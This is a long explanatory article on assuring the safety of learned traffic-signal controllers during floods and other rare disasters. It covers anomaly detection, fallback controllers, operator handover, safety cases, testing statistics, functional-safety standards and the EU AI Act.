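An alarm that combines detector readings can go off when cars enter a road and don't leave it, even if neither count is extreme. If the entrance count is one standard deviation above average, the exit count is one below, and the two normally have a correlation of 0.95, the Mahalanobis distance from average is 6.3. If both counts were one standard deviation above average, it would be only 1.0. Without the exit detector, the alarm would not go off in the first case. The combined alarm would also go off for harmless novelties, such as a stadium crowd.

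On real data, such detectors can be much weaker than this example suggests. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested several on Shifts, a dataset of vehicle movements whose test portion includes cities and weather missing from the training portion. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. Earlier detectors scored between 50.9% and 56.8%, and the researchers' own scored 71.0%.

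Even 71% is low for a system that must rarely raise false alarms. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that only 0.1% of familiar scenes exceed would catch about 1% of unfamiliar ones. However, the study concerns the paths of individual vehicles. A closed bridge should be easier to detect from city traffic than a new city is from a few seconds of driving.

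### A large shift that does no harm

A model doesn't necessarily handle unusual inputs badly. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether the size of a shift in the data predicts how much a forecast worsens. They used two general-purpose forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which can forecast a new series from its recent readings without training on it. The data were about 49 million readings from 1,248 road sensors in California, which measured speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area and flows in San Diego.

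In each of the three datasets, the researchers compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group in a different location. They measured these nine shifts mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every count rises by 10 cars, the distance is 10. They then checked how much the forecast error changed. The table gives the results for San Diego.

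| Shift | Distance (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Change in error, Chronos-2 | Change in error, TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| Most sensors to a group elsewhere | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

Error rose in only two of the nine cases. The largest increase came with the smallest shift. The other came with the change of location in Los Angeles, where errors rose by 19% and 21% although the distance was in the middle of the range for that city. Across all nine cases, larger distances went with smaller increases in error (a correlation of −0.47), but with so few cases this could be chance. The 8.4% increase for TimesFM could also be chance.

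A large shift can be harmless because of how these models prepare their input. They subtract the mean of the recent readings, divide by their standard deviation, make a forecast in those units, and convert it back. For any positive $a$ and any $b$, the forecast $f$ then satisfies

$$f(ax+b)=a\,f(x)+b.$$

Suppose the recent counts are 100, 120 and 140, and the model predicts 160. If the counts were 50, 60 and 70, the standardised input would be identical, so the model would predict 80. If traffic has halved and kept its usual shape, this forecast is as accurate as before relative to the traffic, even though the average count has fallen by 60. The distance mostly reflected such changes in level, which the models remove by standardising their inputs. However, computing the distance on standardised readings did not make it a better predictor of harm.

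The word "harmless" in the title should be read cautiously, because off-peak roads carry fewer cars and errors counted in cars therefore tend to shrink. On one measure of relative error, Chronos-2 got 63% worse in San Diego's off-peak hours. When Bishi and colleagues allowed for differences in difficulty by comparing the models with a simple historical average, the correlation between distance and harm was close to zero. The study therefore shows that these distances didn't identify the dangerous shifts, not that large shifts are safe. The shifts were also much milder than a disaster. Distance was more informative for the signal controller MetaLight, which generally did worse as traffic moved further from its training data.

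The San Diego failure was also hard to repair. Additional training that let Chronos-2 adapt to its recent readings helped on weekdays but raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles. Graph WaveNet, a network built for traffic forecasting, had a weekend error of 29.3 when trained only on weekdays, but 15.4 when an equally large training set included weekends. The best remedy that needed no retraining was to use Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends, which reduced the weekend error to 21.6.

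A closure notice could trigger a switch between models in the same way, but a city facing its first major flood would have no earlier major floods on which to test them. The researchers knew which model to use at weekends because they had tested the candidates on earlier weekends.

### Normal readings and a flooded road

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a junction releases 600 cars an hour onto a single-lane road, and an underpass one kilometre further on has just flooded. The cars leave on green as usual, so every detector at the junction gives a normal reading. At 7 metres per car, the queue takes 143 cars, or about 14 minutes, to reach back to the junction. Until then, the readings' distance from the training data stays near zero, and the controller keeps sending cars towards the water.

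If half the drivers turn round, the queue takes twice as long to reach the junction, though returning cars might produce an unusual count in the other direction. A detector 100 metres before the underpass would help much more than a better statistical test, because a queue of about 14 cars would reach it within a minute and a half.

### Disagreement and growing errors

Another way to detect unfamiliar conditions is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their forecasts. The forecasts should be similar where the data contain many examples but can diverge where there are few, so a wide spread can trigger an alarm.

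Models that share training data can make the same mistakes. On the morning of the landslide in the two-road example, five forecasters trained on the same data would probably all predict about 1,600 cars on road A. In the hurricane experiment, all five networks trained without strong storms underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength. De Vita and colleagues report that one of the earlier detectors scored 52.1% on the Shifts data with five models and 52.8% with one.

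A monitor can also compare each forecast with what happened next. A common method adds up the excess error over time:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error as a multiple of its usual size, and $k$ is the amount the monitor tolerates. Suppose $k$ is 1.5 and the alarm goes off when $S$ passes 5. An error eight times the usual size triggers it immediately, while errors of twice the usual size trigger it after 11 readings, or 55 minutes. The method can therefore detect small, persistent problems that no single reading would reveal.

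In the landslide example, road B's detector would count about 150 cars in the first five minutes against a forecast of 17, which should trigger an immediate alarm. But the forecaster's input then includes the diverted traffic, so its five-minute forecasts may become accurate again while road A is still buried, much as they were in the simulated closure of the Bay Bridge. Hour-ahead forecasts might stay wrong for longer, but the monitor can only check each one an hour after it is made.

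Excluding zero readings can hide the largest forecast errors. Bishi and colleagues left them out when calculating error, as is usual in traffic research, because the datasets also use zero for missing data. A monitor that did the same would discard the best evidence of the landslide, a forecast of 1,600 cars on road A and a count of zero. The detector therefore has to report separately whether it is working, so that the monitor can distinguish a true zero from missing data.

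Forecast error may also be a poor guide to unfamiliar conditions because some familiar scenes are hard to predict. When De Vita and colleagues used their network's forecast error directly as the warning score, they got 51.0%, which is close to chance. They got 71% from the same network by measuring how sensitive the error was to the values entering its last layer.

### Closure notices and other outside facts

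A notice that the underpass has closed avoids most of these problems. The software can look up which forecasts and signal timings depend on the road being open and stop using them, even if the readings look normal. A water gauge, a power company's outage map or a police log can serve the same purpose.

These sources fail when the information is late, wrong or missing, as with the flash-flood advisory in Atlanta. If staff logged the flooded underpass nine minutes late, the junction in the example would already have sent 90 cars towards it. The delay for unusual congestion on Interstate 24 was similar.

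A notice can also refer to the wrong road or remain in the system after the road reopens. Giving each notice an expiry time helps, provided someone checks the road when the notice expires. Reopening the road automatically could send traffic into water that hasn't drained.

### The false-alarm sum

A monitor that checks a junction every five minutes makes

$$12\times24\times365=105{,}120$$

checks a year. If 0.1% of them produce a false alarm, that is about 105 false alarms a year at one junction and 52,560 across 500 junctions. The control centre would get 144 a day, or one every ten minutes. If each took five minutes to investigate, staff would spend 12 hours a day on them.

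Only 2% of the alarms would be genuine if each junction had a two-hour emergency once in ten years and the monitor detected it in 90% of the checks during those two hours. Each junction would then average about two genuine alarms a year. Staff who have investigated fifty false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would still let through many false alarms, because roadworks or a faulty sensor can make readings unusual for hours. If false alarms were independent, the whole city would get three in a row about once in 19 years. But if each has a 50% chance of repeating at the next check, more than 13,000 checks a year would complete a run of three. Waiting also adds ten minutes, during which another 100 cars head for the underpass.

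The monitor could instead wait for alarms at several neighbouring junctions. This would filter out most false alarms from faulty sensors, but not those caused by a public holiday, which can make traffic unusual everywhere. It might also miss a landslide that affects only two or three junctions.

The number of false alarms a city can tolerate depends on what they trigger. If each one puts a junction on a simpler controller for 15 minutes, 105 of them take up 26 hours, or 0.3% of the year, which drivers would hardly notice. A sensitive threshold therefore makes sense for switching controllers automatically, with a stricter one for calling staff.

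### What a conflict monitor can't prevent

The conflict monitor is a much older safeguard and needs no traffic data. In an American signal cabinet, it compares the voltages at the lights with a stored table of the signals that may be on together. If two conflicting greens stay on for about half a second, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lights and sets them flashing. Because it is a separate device, it works the same way whether the signal timing comes from an engineer's software or a neural network.

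But a single green light doesn't conflict with any other signal, even if the road beyond is under water, so all 143 cars in the example would cross the junction lawfully and without danger from cross traffic. The learned controllers in the T-REX simulator could choose only compatible phases, with a yellow light between them, and Nguyen and colleagues still found that blockages increased travel times under these controllers.

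To keep traffic away from the flood, the system also needs a rule that no phase may release cars into a road marked as closed. The rule requires a map that links each movement at the junction to the road it feeds, and someone has to mark the closure. It is also awkward to apply where one green light serves both drivers going straight ahead and drivers turning off before the water. Keeping that light red traps people who have a safe way out, and some drivers will eventually assume the signal is broken and cross anyway. A barrier beyond the last safe turning would work better.

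### Switching to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can check conditions that a conflict monitor doesn't. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy proposes each move of a car merging onto a simulated highway. The monitor allows the move unless it would break a safety condition based on the distance to other vehicles, in which case it selects the available move with the lowest predicted risk instead. This requires no retraining.

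The method suits merging because the danger is close to the car and easy to measure. For a traffic signal, the harm from a green light may occur a kilometre away and many minutes later. It is easier for a monitor at the junction to check whether the controller's information is good enough to act on than to measure that harm.

Jiang, Qin and colleagues (not the Jiang team that forecast evacuation traffic) published BlindLight in 2024. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it uses a learned policy to control the signals while the observations are good and switches to a cyclic policy when they deteriorate. This protects against failed sensors, but a flood that leaves the sensors working wouldn't trigger the switch.

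Tests with failed detectors show why a simple fallback can be useful. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated a junction in Tempe, Arizona. When 5% of its detectors failed, average travel time was 172 seconds with a learned controller called PressLight and 198 seconds with a fixed signal plan. When 70% failed, PressLight's time rose to 425 seconds, while the fixed plan's stayed at 198 because it doesn't use detectors. The max-pressure rule, which is designed by hand rather than learned, rose from 273 to 504 seconds, so a hand-designed controller isn't necessarily a good fallback.

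The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* describes actuated control as the prevailing practice, so staff should know how it behaves. If a road has closed but the detectors still work, actuated control can lengthen the green for diverted traffic, whereas a stored plan would keep giving green time to the empty approach. If the detectors have failed, the stored plan is probably safer.

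Software can also try to repair the readings instead of switching controllers. Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies for mismatches between simulation and use, including several for bad sensor data. When detectors failed, the controller often performed worse with even the best remedy than with none. These results come from single simulation runs, but they are a reason to test any repair method at the junction where it will be used before installing it.

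Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer repair method in conditions closer to real use. Their paper, *MDRC*, whose first author also led the work on RobustLight, puts a diffusion model between the sensors and an unchanged controller. They took an hour of readings from a real junction, disabled half of the 12 detector channels, and found that the model could recover much of the missing pattern. They also connected roadside radars, a server and a commercial signal controller for 9.16 hours. The system produced a decision in 99.79% of the one-second cycles, and no decision fell outside the signal plan. A roadside computer checked each recommended phase and its timing before passing it on.

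That hardware test leaves open whether repaired data can guide a junction through a disaster. The team measured the repair model's speed separately from the long run, so the run is evidence only that the equipment works together. The method also relies on a separate detector to identify bad readings. In its experiments, the team applied the repair directly to corrupted readings, so the results don't include the effect of missed or false alarms.

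Engineers can reduce the need to hand over control by giving the learned part less power. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), the learned part only decides how to combine several versions of the max-pressure rule, and the combined rule sets the signal phase. The design is meant to preserve the max-pressure rule's stability, which roughly means that queues stay bounded as long as the network has enough capacity for the traffic, though it may not during a flood.

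The system needs a rule for ending the fallback, whatever form it takes. If the learned controller returns as soon as the readings look normal, the junction may switch back and forth every few minutes, and each change can disrupt coordination with neighbouring junctions. After a disaster, normal readings may only mean that drivers have stopped trying to use a closed road. It is safer to wait until someone has confirmed that the road is open.

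### Handing over to people

A simpler controller can keep the lights running, but it can't determine why cars have stopped. A person can, given enough time, by looking at a camera or calling the police. If the alarm goes off only when the queue reaches the junction, 143 cars have already passed. If the operator then needs six minutes to find the right camera and identify the flood, another 60 may follow. The fallback should therefore start at once, without waiting for the operator.

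Learned signal control is still too rare for traffic control rooms to have much experience of such handovers, so the most useful evidence comes from other industries. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, publishes widely used guidance on control-room alarms. It considers fewer than one alarm every ten minutes very likely to be acceptable in normal operation. The false alarms from the 500 junctions would reach that limit even without alarms for broken lights, crashes or real emergencies.

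During an emergency, the rate can be far higher. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, according to the British safety regulator's investigation. They had at most a few seconds for each one, and the important alarms were mixed in with many that didn't matter.

Waymo's remote staff fell behind during the San Francisco blackout when too many requests for help arrived at once. A flood could cause a similar surge in a traffic control room. If 100 junctions need attention at once, and each takes one of three operators four minutes, the operators will not reach the last junction for more than two hours. A better system would group the alarms by district and give the operator one decision, such as whether to start a prepared plan that limits traffic into the flooded area. The alert should also list the evidence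 behind it and any detectors that have stopped reporting, since working this out may take an operator several minutes.

Operators may also be out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work through which people maintain their skills and leaves them the cases too hard for the machine. Air France Flight 447, for example, crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Traffic operators usually have more time than pilots, but they too might have to take over when sensors have failed.

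If a city with 20 operators needs one of them to take over from the learned system four times a year, each operator will do so about once every five years. Practising for an hour a month on ordinary days would give them much more experience. A city could also alternate weekly between learned and manual control, as the Chinese trial of a language model did. Regular practice also tests the fallback, since a stored plan that nobody has retimed for years may no longer suit even normal traffic.

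## What safety assurance would require

Regular practice can show whether operators and fallbacks work, but a city must first decide whether to allow a learned controller to run. Railways and nuclear operators make such decisions using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Public examples for learned signal control are hard to find, so the example below is invented.

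### A safety case for one district

The district has twelve junctions with signals, two underpasses, a riverside road that floods, and a hospital. A learned controller proposes the next phase at each junction every ten seconds. The system falls back to actuated control while the detectors work and to a stored plan when they don't. A rule outside the learned controller stops any signal from releasing traffic onto a road marked as closed.

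Safety assurance would have to show that, on days with a flood warning, people are no more likely to be killed, hurt or reached late by an ambulance under the learned controller than under actuated control. The test has to be a comparison because a flood is dangerous under any controller. It covers only flood-warning days because, in a yearly average, slight improvements on 364 days could offset one terrible day.

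The learned part may run only while all of these conditions hold:

- Each flood-prone road is either open, with less than 10 cm of water on its gauge, or closed by a barrier and marked as closed in the software.
- All twelve junctions have power and a working link to the control centre.
- The detectors beyond both underpasses work, and so do at least nine in ten of the others.
- Traffic is no more than 10% above the heaviest that engineers used in testing.
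- No other road in the district is closed.

A blackout, a landslide or the closure of a fourth road therefore turns the learned part off, however well it seems to be coping.

Limiting the case to three flood-prone roads keeps testing manageable. Each road is open or closed, which gives eight combinations, and engineers can run thousands of variations of each combination with different traffic and closure times. Ten such roads would give 1,024 combinations, and twenty would give more than a million.

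The next step is to list what could go wrong, and to find a safeguard and evidence for each hazard.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens | Conflict monitor in each cabinet | Bench test of every conflicting pair of signals |
| Green light sends cars towards a flooded road | Closed-road rule and automatic barriers | Tests of all eight combinations, and timed drills |
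| Queue traps cars in an underpass | Earlier closure when traffic beyond it is slow | Simulated queues compared with measured ones |
| Detour delays ambulances | Priority requests that bypass the learned part | Timed runs to the hospital on each detour |
| Learned timings cause worse jams than actuated control | Limits on green times, and a switch to the fallback when queues pass a set length | Simulation, withheld closures and trials in wet weather |
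| Fallback doesn't start | Timer in the cabinet that switches over when valid commands stop | Repeated disconnection tests at every junction |

Any automatic controller would need most of these safeguards. Traffic jams are the hazard for which the city most needs evidence about the learned controller's own decisions.

Each row also needs numbers. An example is the green light that sends cars towards an underpass one kilometre away. In the faster of the two floods described earlier, water rises 3 cm a minute, so it goes from 10 cm to 30 cm in 400 seconds. The gauge reports once a minute, its message takes up to 10 seconds, the junction needs 30 seconds to end the green properly, and the last car takes 90 seconds to reach the underpass at 40 km/h. These total 190 seconds, leaving a margin of 210 seconds.

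If an operator has to confirm the flood first and takes six minutes to do so, the total is 550 seconds, and the last cars arrive two and a half minutes after the water has reached 30 cm. The safety case holds only if the switch is automatic. It also fails in heavy traffic, because a car moving at 5 km/h takes 12 minutes to cover the kilometre. The closure rule therefore has to act below 10 cm when traffic ahead is slow.

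### Why experience alone can't supply the evidence

A city might prefer to skip the argument and point to a good record. Suppose the controller fails, meaning it breaks the claim, in a fraction $p$ of disasters. If disasters are independent, the chance of seeing $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this chance has to be at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

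$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

The city needs 299 disasters without a single failure. With one failure, it needs 473.

A district with a serious flood every two years would take 598 years to record 299 floods. In ten years it would have about five. Even if the controller handled all five well, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence would be $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. The roughly 3,600 ordinary days in between hardly help, since they don't test what happens when a road floods.

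Pooling many districts has the same weakness as pooling underpasses, because neighbours flood in the same storms. Sixty districts with the same software might record 300 floods in ten years. If those floods came from ten large storms, and the controller did equally well or badly throughout each storm, they would count as only ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be 26%.

The software will also change over ten years. A retrained network is a different controller, and its developer has to argue that the old record still applies to it. The record is evidence only about the kinds of disaster it includes, so 299 floods would be little evidence of how the system would handle an earthquake.

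The calculation assumes that the city knows nothing else about the controller. Engineers who can inspect a simple rule and prove what it does need far fewer trials. Most of the other evidence about a neural network has to come from tests.

### Testing for disasters that haven't happened

A simulator can produce 299 floods in an afternoon. Let $p_{\text{sim}}$ be the controller's failure rate in simulated floods, and let $\delta$ be the share of real floods in which it would fail although the simulator shows it succeeding. If the simulated floods have the same mix as real ones, then

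$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\delta.$$

After 10,000 simulated floods without a failure, $p_{\text{sim}}$ is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If $\delta$ is 2%, the real failure rate could still be 2.03%, and a million more runs would hardly lower that. To show that $\delta$ is below 1% from comparisons of the simulator with real floods alone, engineers would need 299 comparisons without a miss, the same number as before. But these comparisons are easier to collect, because engineers can check the simulator's traffic against recordings of any flood or road closure, including those from cities with no learned controller.

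Assumptions about drivers are a likely source of error. Nguyen and colleagues point out that studies of learned control during incidents generally don't let simulated drivers change route, while one earlier simulator rerouted every upstream driver who had planned to use the blocked road. In their simulator, T-REX, each driver who knows about the incident may divert, with a probability that depends on the expected gain.

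The assumed share of drivers who divert can decide whether a controller passes. Suppose an underpass that normally carries 600 cars an hour is closed, and the signals on the detour can handle 400 extra cars an hour. If no simulated driver diverts, the detour stays clear and the queue forms at the barrier. If everyone diverts, a queue on the detour grows by 200 cars an hour and may block access to the hospital. Engineers should test diversion rates from zero to 100% and require the controller to pass throughout that range.

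Random simulation can also miss rare combinations of conditions. If one simulated flood in 100,000 leads to disaster, 10,000 random runs have only a 9.5% chance of including one. Researchers working on aircraft collision-avoidance software developed a better search method called adaptive stress testing, in which a second algorithm varies the simulated conditions and is rewarded for bringing the tested system closer to failure. For the district, the worst case it finds might be a detector failing beside the hospital four minutes after the second underpass closes. Engineers can then fix the fault before it affects real traffic.

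A search that finds no failures doesn't establish a failure rate, because its cases aren't a random sample and the algorithm may have missed some failures. A search may also find failures that exist only in the simulator. For instance, T-REX instantly moves a vehicle elsewhere if it occupies the spot where an incident must start. This is a sensible programming shortcut, but a search algorithm could produce failures that depend on it.

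Tests on withheld disasters address a different worry, that a controller has learned only the cases in its training. In the example district, developers could train on one closure at a time and test on two or three together. To support a wider claim, they could gather six types of disruption, such as floods, snow and bridge closures, then train on five and test on the sixth, repeating this until they have tested on every type. They would have to keep every recording of a withheld event out of training, which the random split in the Hurricane Ian study didn't ensure.

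Even if the controller passes on all six types, six is a small sample. On the generous assumption that the types are random draws from all possible disasters, the upper limit on the chance of failing on a seventh is 39%. The rotation also tests the training method rather than the final controller, which will have trained on all six. If developers adjust the design after each bad result, they gradually fit it to the withheld types, so an independent team should keep at least one type secret until the design is final.

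Emergency exercises test the parts of the response that a traffic simulator leaves out. Early on a Sunday morning, staff could feed the system a false gauge reading, close the underpass and disconnect one signal cabinet without telling the operator on duty which cabinet it was. They would learn whether the barrier comes down, whether the closure reaches navigation apps and whether the operator understands the alarm, and they could time each step. If stopping the traffic takes 260 seconds rather than the planned 190, the margin in the faster flood falls from 210 seconds to 140.

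Exercises also provide data for the simulator, since staff can count how many drivers turn back and where they go. But on a dry Sunday there is little traffic, nobody is frightened, and no water gets into the equipment cabinets, so a successful exercise is only weak evidence of how the system would perform in a storm on a busy weekday evening.

### Is a verified fallback enough?

Some engineers think most of this testing of the learned part is unnecessary. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha made the classic argument that a complex controller can run a system as long as a simple, verified one is ready to take over before anything dangerous happens. Safety then depends on the simple controller and the switch, so nobody has to prove anything about the complex one.

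Evidence that the switch to the fallback works is much easier to collect. If each of the twelve junctions tests its switch once a week, the district will have 300 tests after 25 weeks. If all succeed and the tests are independent, the city can be 95% confident that the switch fails less than 1% of the time under test conditions. A similar record for the learned controller in floods would take centuries. Retraining the network also leaves the fallback unchanged, so its test record doesn't have to start over.

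Others want evidence about the learned part itself. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a separate argument for the machine-learned component inside the larger safety case. Part of the reason is that the safety of the whole system depends on how often the fallback has to act. A fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about once in 10,000 years if the learned controller needs it once a decade, but about once in 19 years if the controller needs it every week. Estimating how often the controller will need the fallback requires data on the controller itself.

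A flood can also cause the learned controller and its fallback to fail together. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous decision in 10% of floods and the fallback fails in 1%. If these failures are independent, both occur in 0.1% of floods. But if water in a shared cabinet or a faulty shared gauge causes both to fail in another 0.5%, the total is about 0.6%, six times as high. Testing the switch to the fallback every week in dry weather wouldn't reveal these shared causes of failure.

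The strongest reason to want more than a fallback is that a road network has no completely safe state. Drivers beside rising water can't stop and wait, as a train usually can. Falling back to actuated control keeps traffic moving, but it may be a poor way to empty a flooding neighbourhood. The switch also has to happen early enough, because a learned controller can build up a jam for twenty minutes while each decision looks acceptable, leaving the roads already jammed when the fallback takes over.

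The case for relying on a fallback is convincing for conflicting greens, which the conflict monitor stops within a second, and fairly convincing for closed roads, provided someone marks the closure. It is weak for jams and delayed ambulances. For these, the example district would need evidence that the learned controller does no worse than actuated control across the eight combinations, and would have to turn the learned controller off where that evidence is missing.

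### What standards ask for

The best-known general standard for safety electronics is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers who follow it identify hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and give the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function needed at most once a year, level 1 means it fails less than one time in ten, level 2 less than one in a hundred, and level 3 less than one in a thousand. Showing these rates by failure-free trials alone would take 29, 299 and 2,995 trials respectively.

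Because such numbers are unattainable for most software, the standard relies mainly on careful development, with written requirements, reviews, tests and independent assessment. This suits the closed-road rule well, because an assessor can find and check the few lines of code that stop signals from releasing cars into a closed road. A trained network has no such lines, because its behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of parameters.

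IEC (2010) published the second edition of the software part in April 2010, before learned signal control was a practical question. Its tables advise against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of the third edition's first part, and its formal enquiry ended in May 2025. According to an IEC summary, the revision will include more detailed requirements on staff competence and on the independence of the people doing the assurance. Catalogue forecasts for finishing the revision have ranged from September to November 2026, so a city that signs a contract now should check which edition applies.

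The revision covers AI more directly. A draft of the new software part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, sorts AI into three classes and refers to two ISO/IEC documents for details. Roughly, existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods. A network trained by reinforcement learning to choose signal phases would probably be in class II at best.

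The older of the two documents, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The example district mostly uses conventional protection, which is the easiest of the three to assess.

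Its successor, TS 22440, covers the same ground and also addresses how security threats can affect safety, according to BSI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples, may be the most useful part to a road authority. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

AMLAS gives more practical help with the learned component. Its six stages run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. In the district, the developer would have to make the claim about ambulances measurable, perhaps by specifying that no approach on the hospital route has a queue longer than 150 metres for more than five minutes. The developer would then show that the training data cover all eight closure combinations, and a separate team would verify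 the network on data the developer had never used. The basic guidance dates from 2021 and is mainly for supervised learning. In 2025, York researchers proposed an adaptation for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL. Neither version sets a pass mark, so the city and its assessor still have to agree on one.

Road authorities' own requirements for signals concern the operation of the lights more than the strategy behind it. The European standard EN 12675 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including how they respond to conflicting greens. The American *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (11th edition, December 2023) advises a yellow light of three to six seconds and generally forbids varying its length from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan. Meeting these requirements would not prevent a learned controller from sending traffic towards a flood.

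### Traffic signals under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it can apply to the controller's decisions. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. Providers of such systems must meet a list of duties before putting them into service.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as a high-risk safety component. In a related example, a controller that communicates with road users, they list gridlock and blocked emergency services as possible results of a malfunction. Under the guidelines, a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything is not high-risk. Google's Green Light, which advises city engineers, would therefore probably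 not be high-risk either.

Two months after the guidelines came out in May 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation don't qualify. A controller sold to shorten queues could still be covered, however, because the next paragraph includes any system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety", whatever its purpose.

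A controller that sets the lights beside a flood-prone underpass probably still counts as high-risk, since a bad decision could trap cars or delay an ambulance. A vendor could argue that the fallback prevents this, and the draft guidelines do tell assessors to consider backup systems, so the engineers' dispute about fallbacks is likely to become a legal one too. Having a person approve the plans won't change the classification by itself, because the guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems rather than a way to avoid the category.

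A bigger gap is that the European Commission reads the category as covering only road authorities and operators that a member state has identified as critical entities under a separate directive on resilience. Two cities could run the same controller on equally dangerous streets, yet the duties might apply in only one. This reading was still a draft, and Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration* reports that the consultation on it ran until 23 July 2026. The Commission also notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

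For systems that do fall into the category, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in themselves and their surroundings, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires that they be designed so people can oversee them. The staff in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. The 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged.

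These duties suit the example district fairly well, but they don't specify a failure rate or list the disasters to test. A provider who tests blocked lanes and a provider who tests all eight flood combinations could both claim appropriate robustness. The Act requires providers to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which in a flood-prone district surely include floods worse than any in the traffic data. It is harder to say whether a landslide that cuts a road and the power supply together is reasonably foreseeable.

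Technical standards should eventually fill in such details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially listed, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers of traffic-signal systems also assess their own compliance, because under the Act as amended, biometric systems are the only listed high-risk uses that can require an outside assessment body.

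The duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. For a system already in service by then, they apply only after a significant change to its design, and further units of the same type and model get the same exemption. Whether retraining the network counts as a significant change may well be disputed. The European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which run most traffic signals, whether or not their design changes. A learned controller that a city installs in early 2027 could therefore operate through several flood seasons before the duties apply.

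### The American approach

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in traffic signals. The signal manual regulates what drivers see, and a federal rule requires a systems-engineering analysis for traffic technology that receives federal highway money. The analysis is scaled to the project and covers requirements, alternatives, testing procedures and the resources needed for operation. The rule applies equally to hand-written optimisers and neural networks, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI. But it does not specifically require testing for conditions outside the training data, and state and local engineers decide how much evidence is enough.

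American recall rules cover vehicle software but not roadside signals. After Waymo's software drove cars into floodwater, the remedy had to reach every copy of it. If a learned signal controller sent traffic towards a flood in one city, federal regulators couldn't use those rules to have the same policy withdrawn from other cities. Each city would need a contract requiring the vendor to report serious faults found elsewhere and suspend the affected version.

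### Introducing the controller in stages

A safety case written before installation depends on forecasts of how the controller will behave, so the city should give it control gradually and check each forecast. A cautious first use is planning, where a bad suggestion would only waste some of an engineer's time. AlphaGalileo suggests that a controller trained on disruptions could support contingency planning and tests on a virtual copy of the network.

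The next stage is to run the controller on live data without letting it change the lights, as the Interstate 24 team did with its speed-limit policy for two months. For the district, this should last at least one full rainy season. Staff can see how often the learned part selects an unusual signal timing, how often its monitor would have switched it off, and whether it would have released cars towards a closed road. The trial can't show how its choices would have affected traffic, because if it selects a long eastbound green and the existing controller gives a short one, the queues that follow result from the short one.

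The learned part could then control one junction away from the underpasses on dry days, then all twelve junctions, and only later the district during a flood warning. Before each step, it should meet conditions that the city has set in advance. Before the controller runs in wet weather, for example, the city might require 300 successful switches to the fallback, an exercise that meets the 190-second limit, and no unexplained green signal towards a closed road in the shadow trial. The city should set these conditions early because a council that has already announced the project will be under pressure to find the results good enough.

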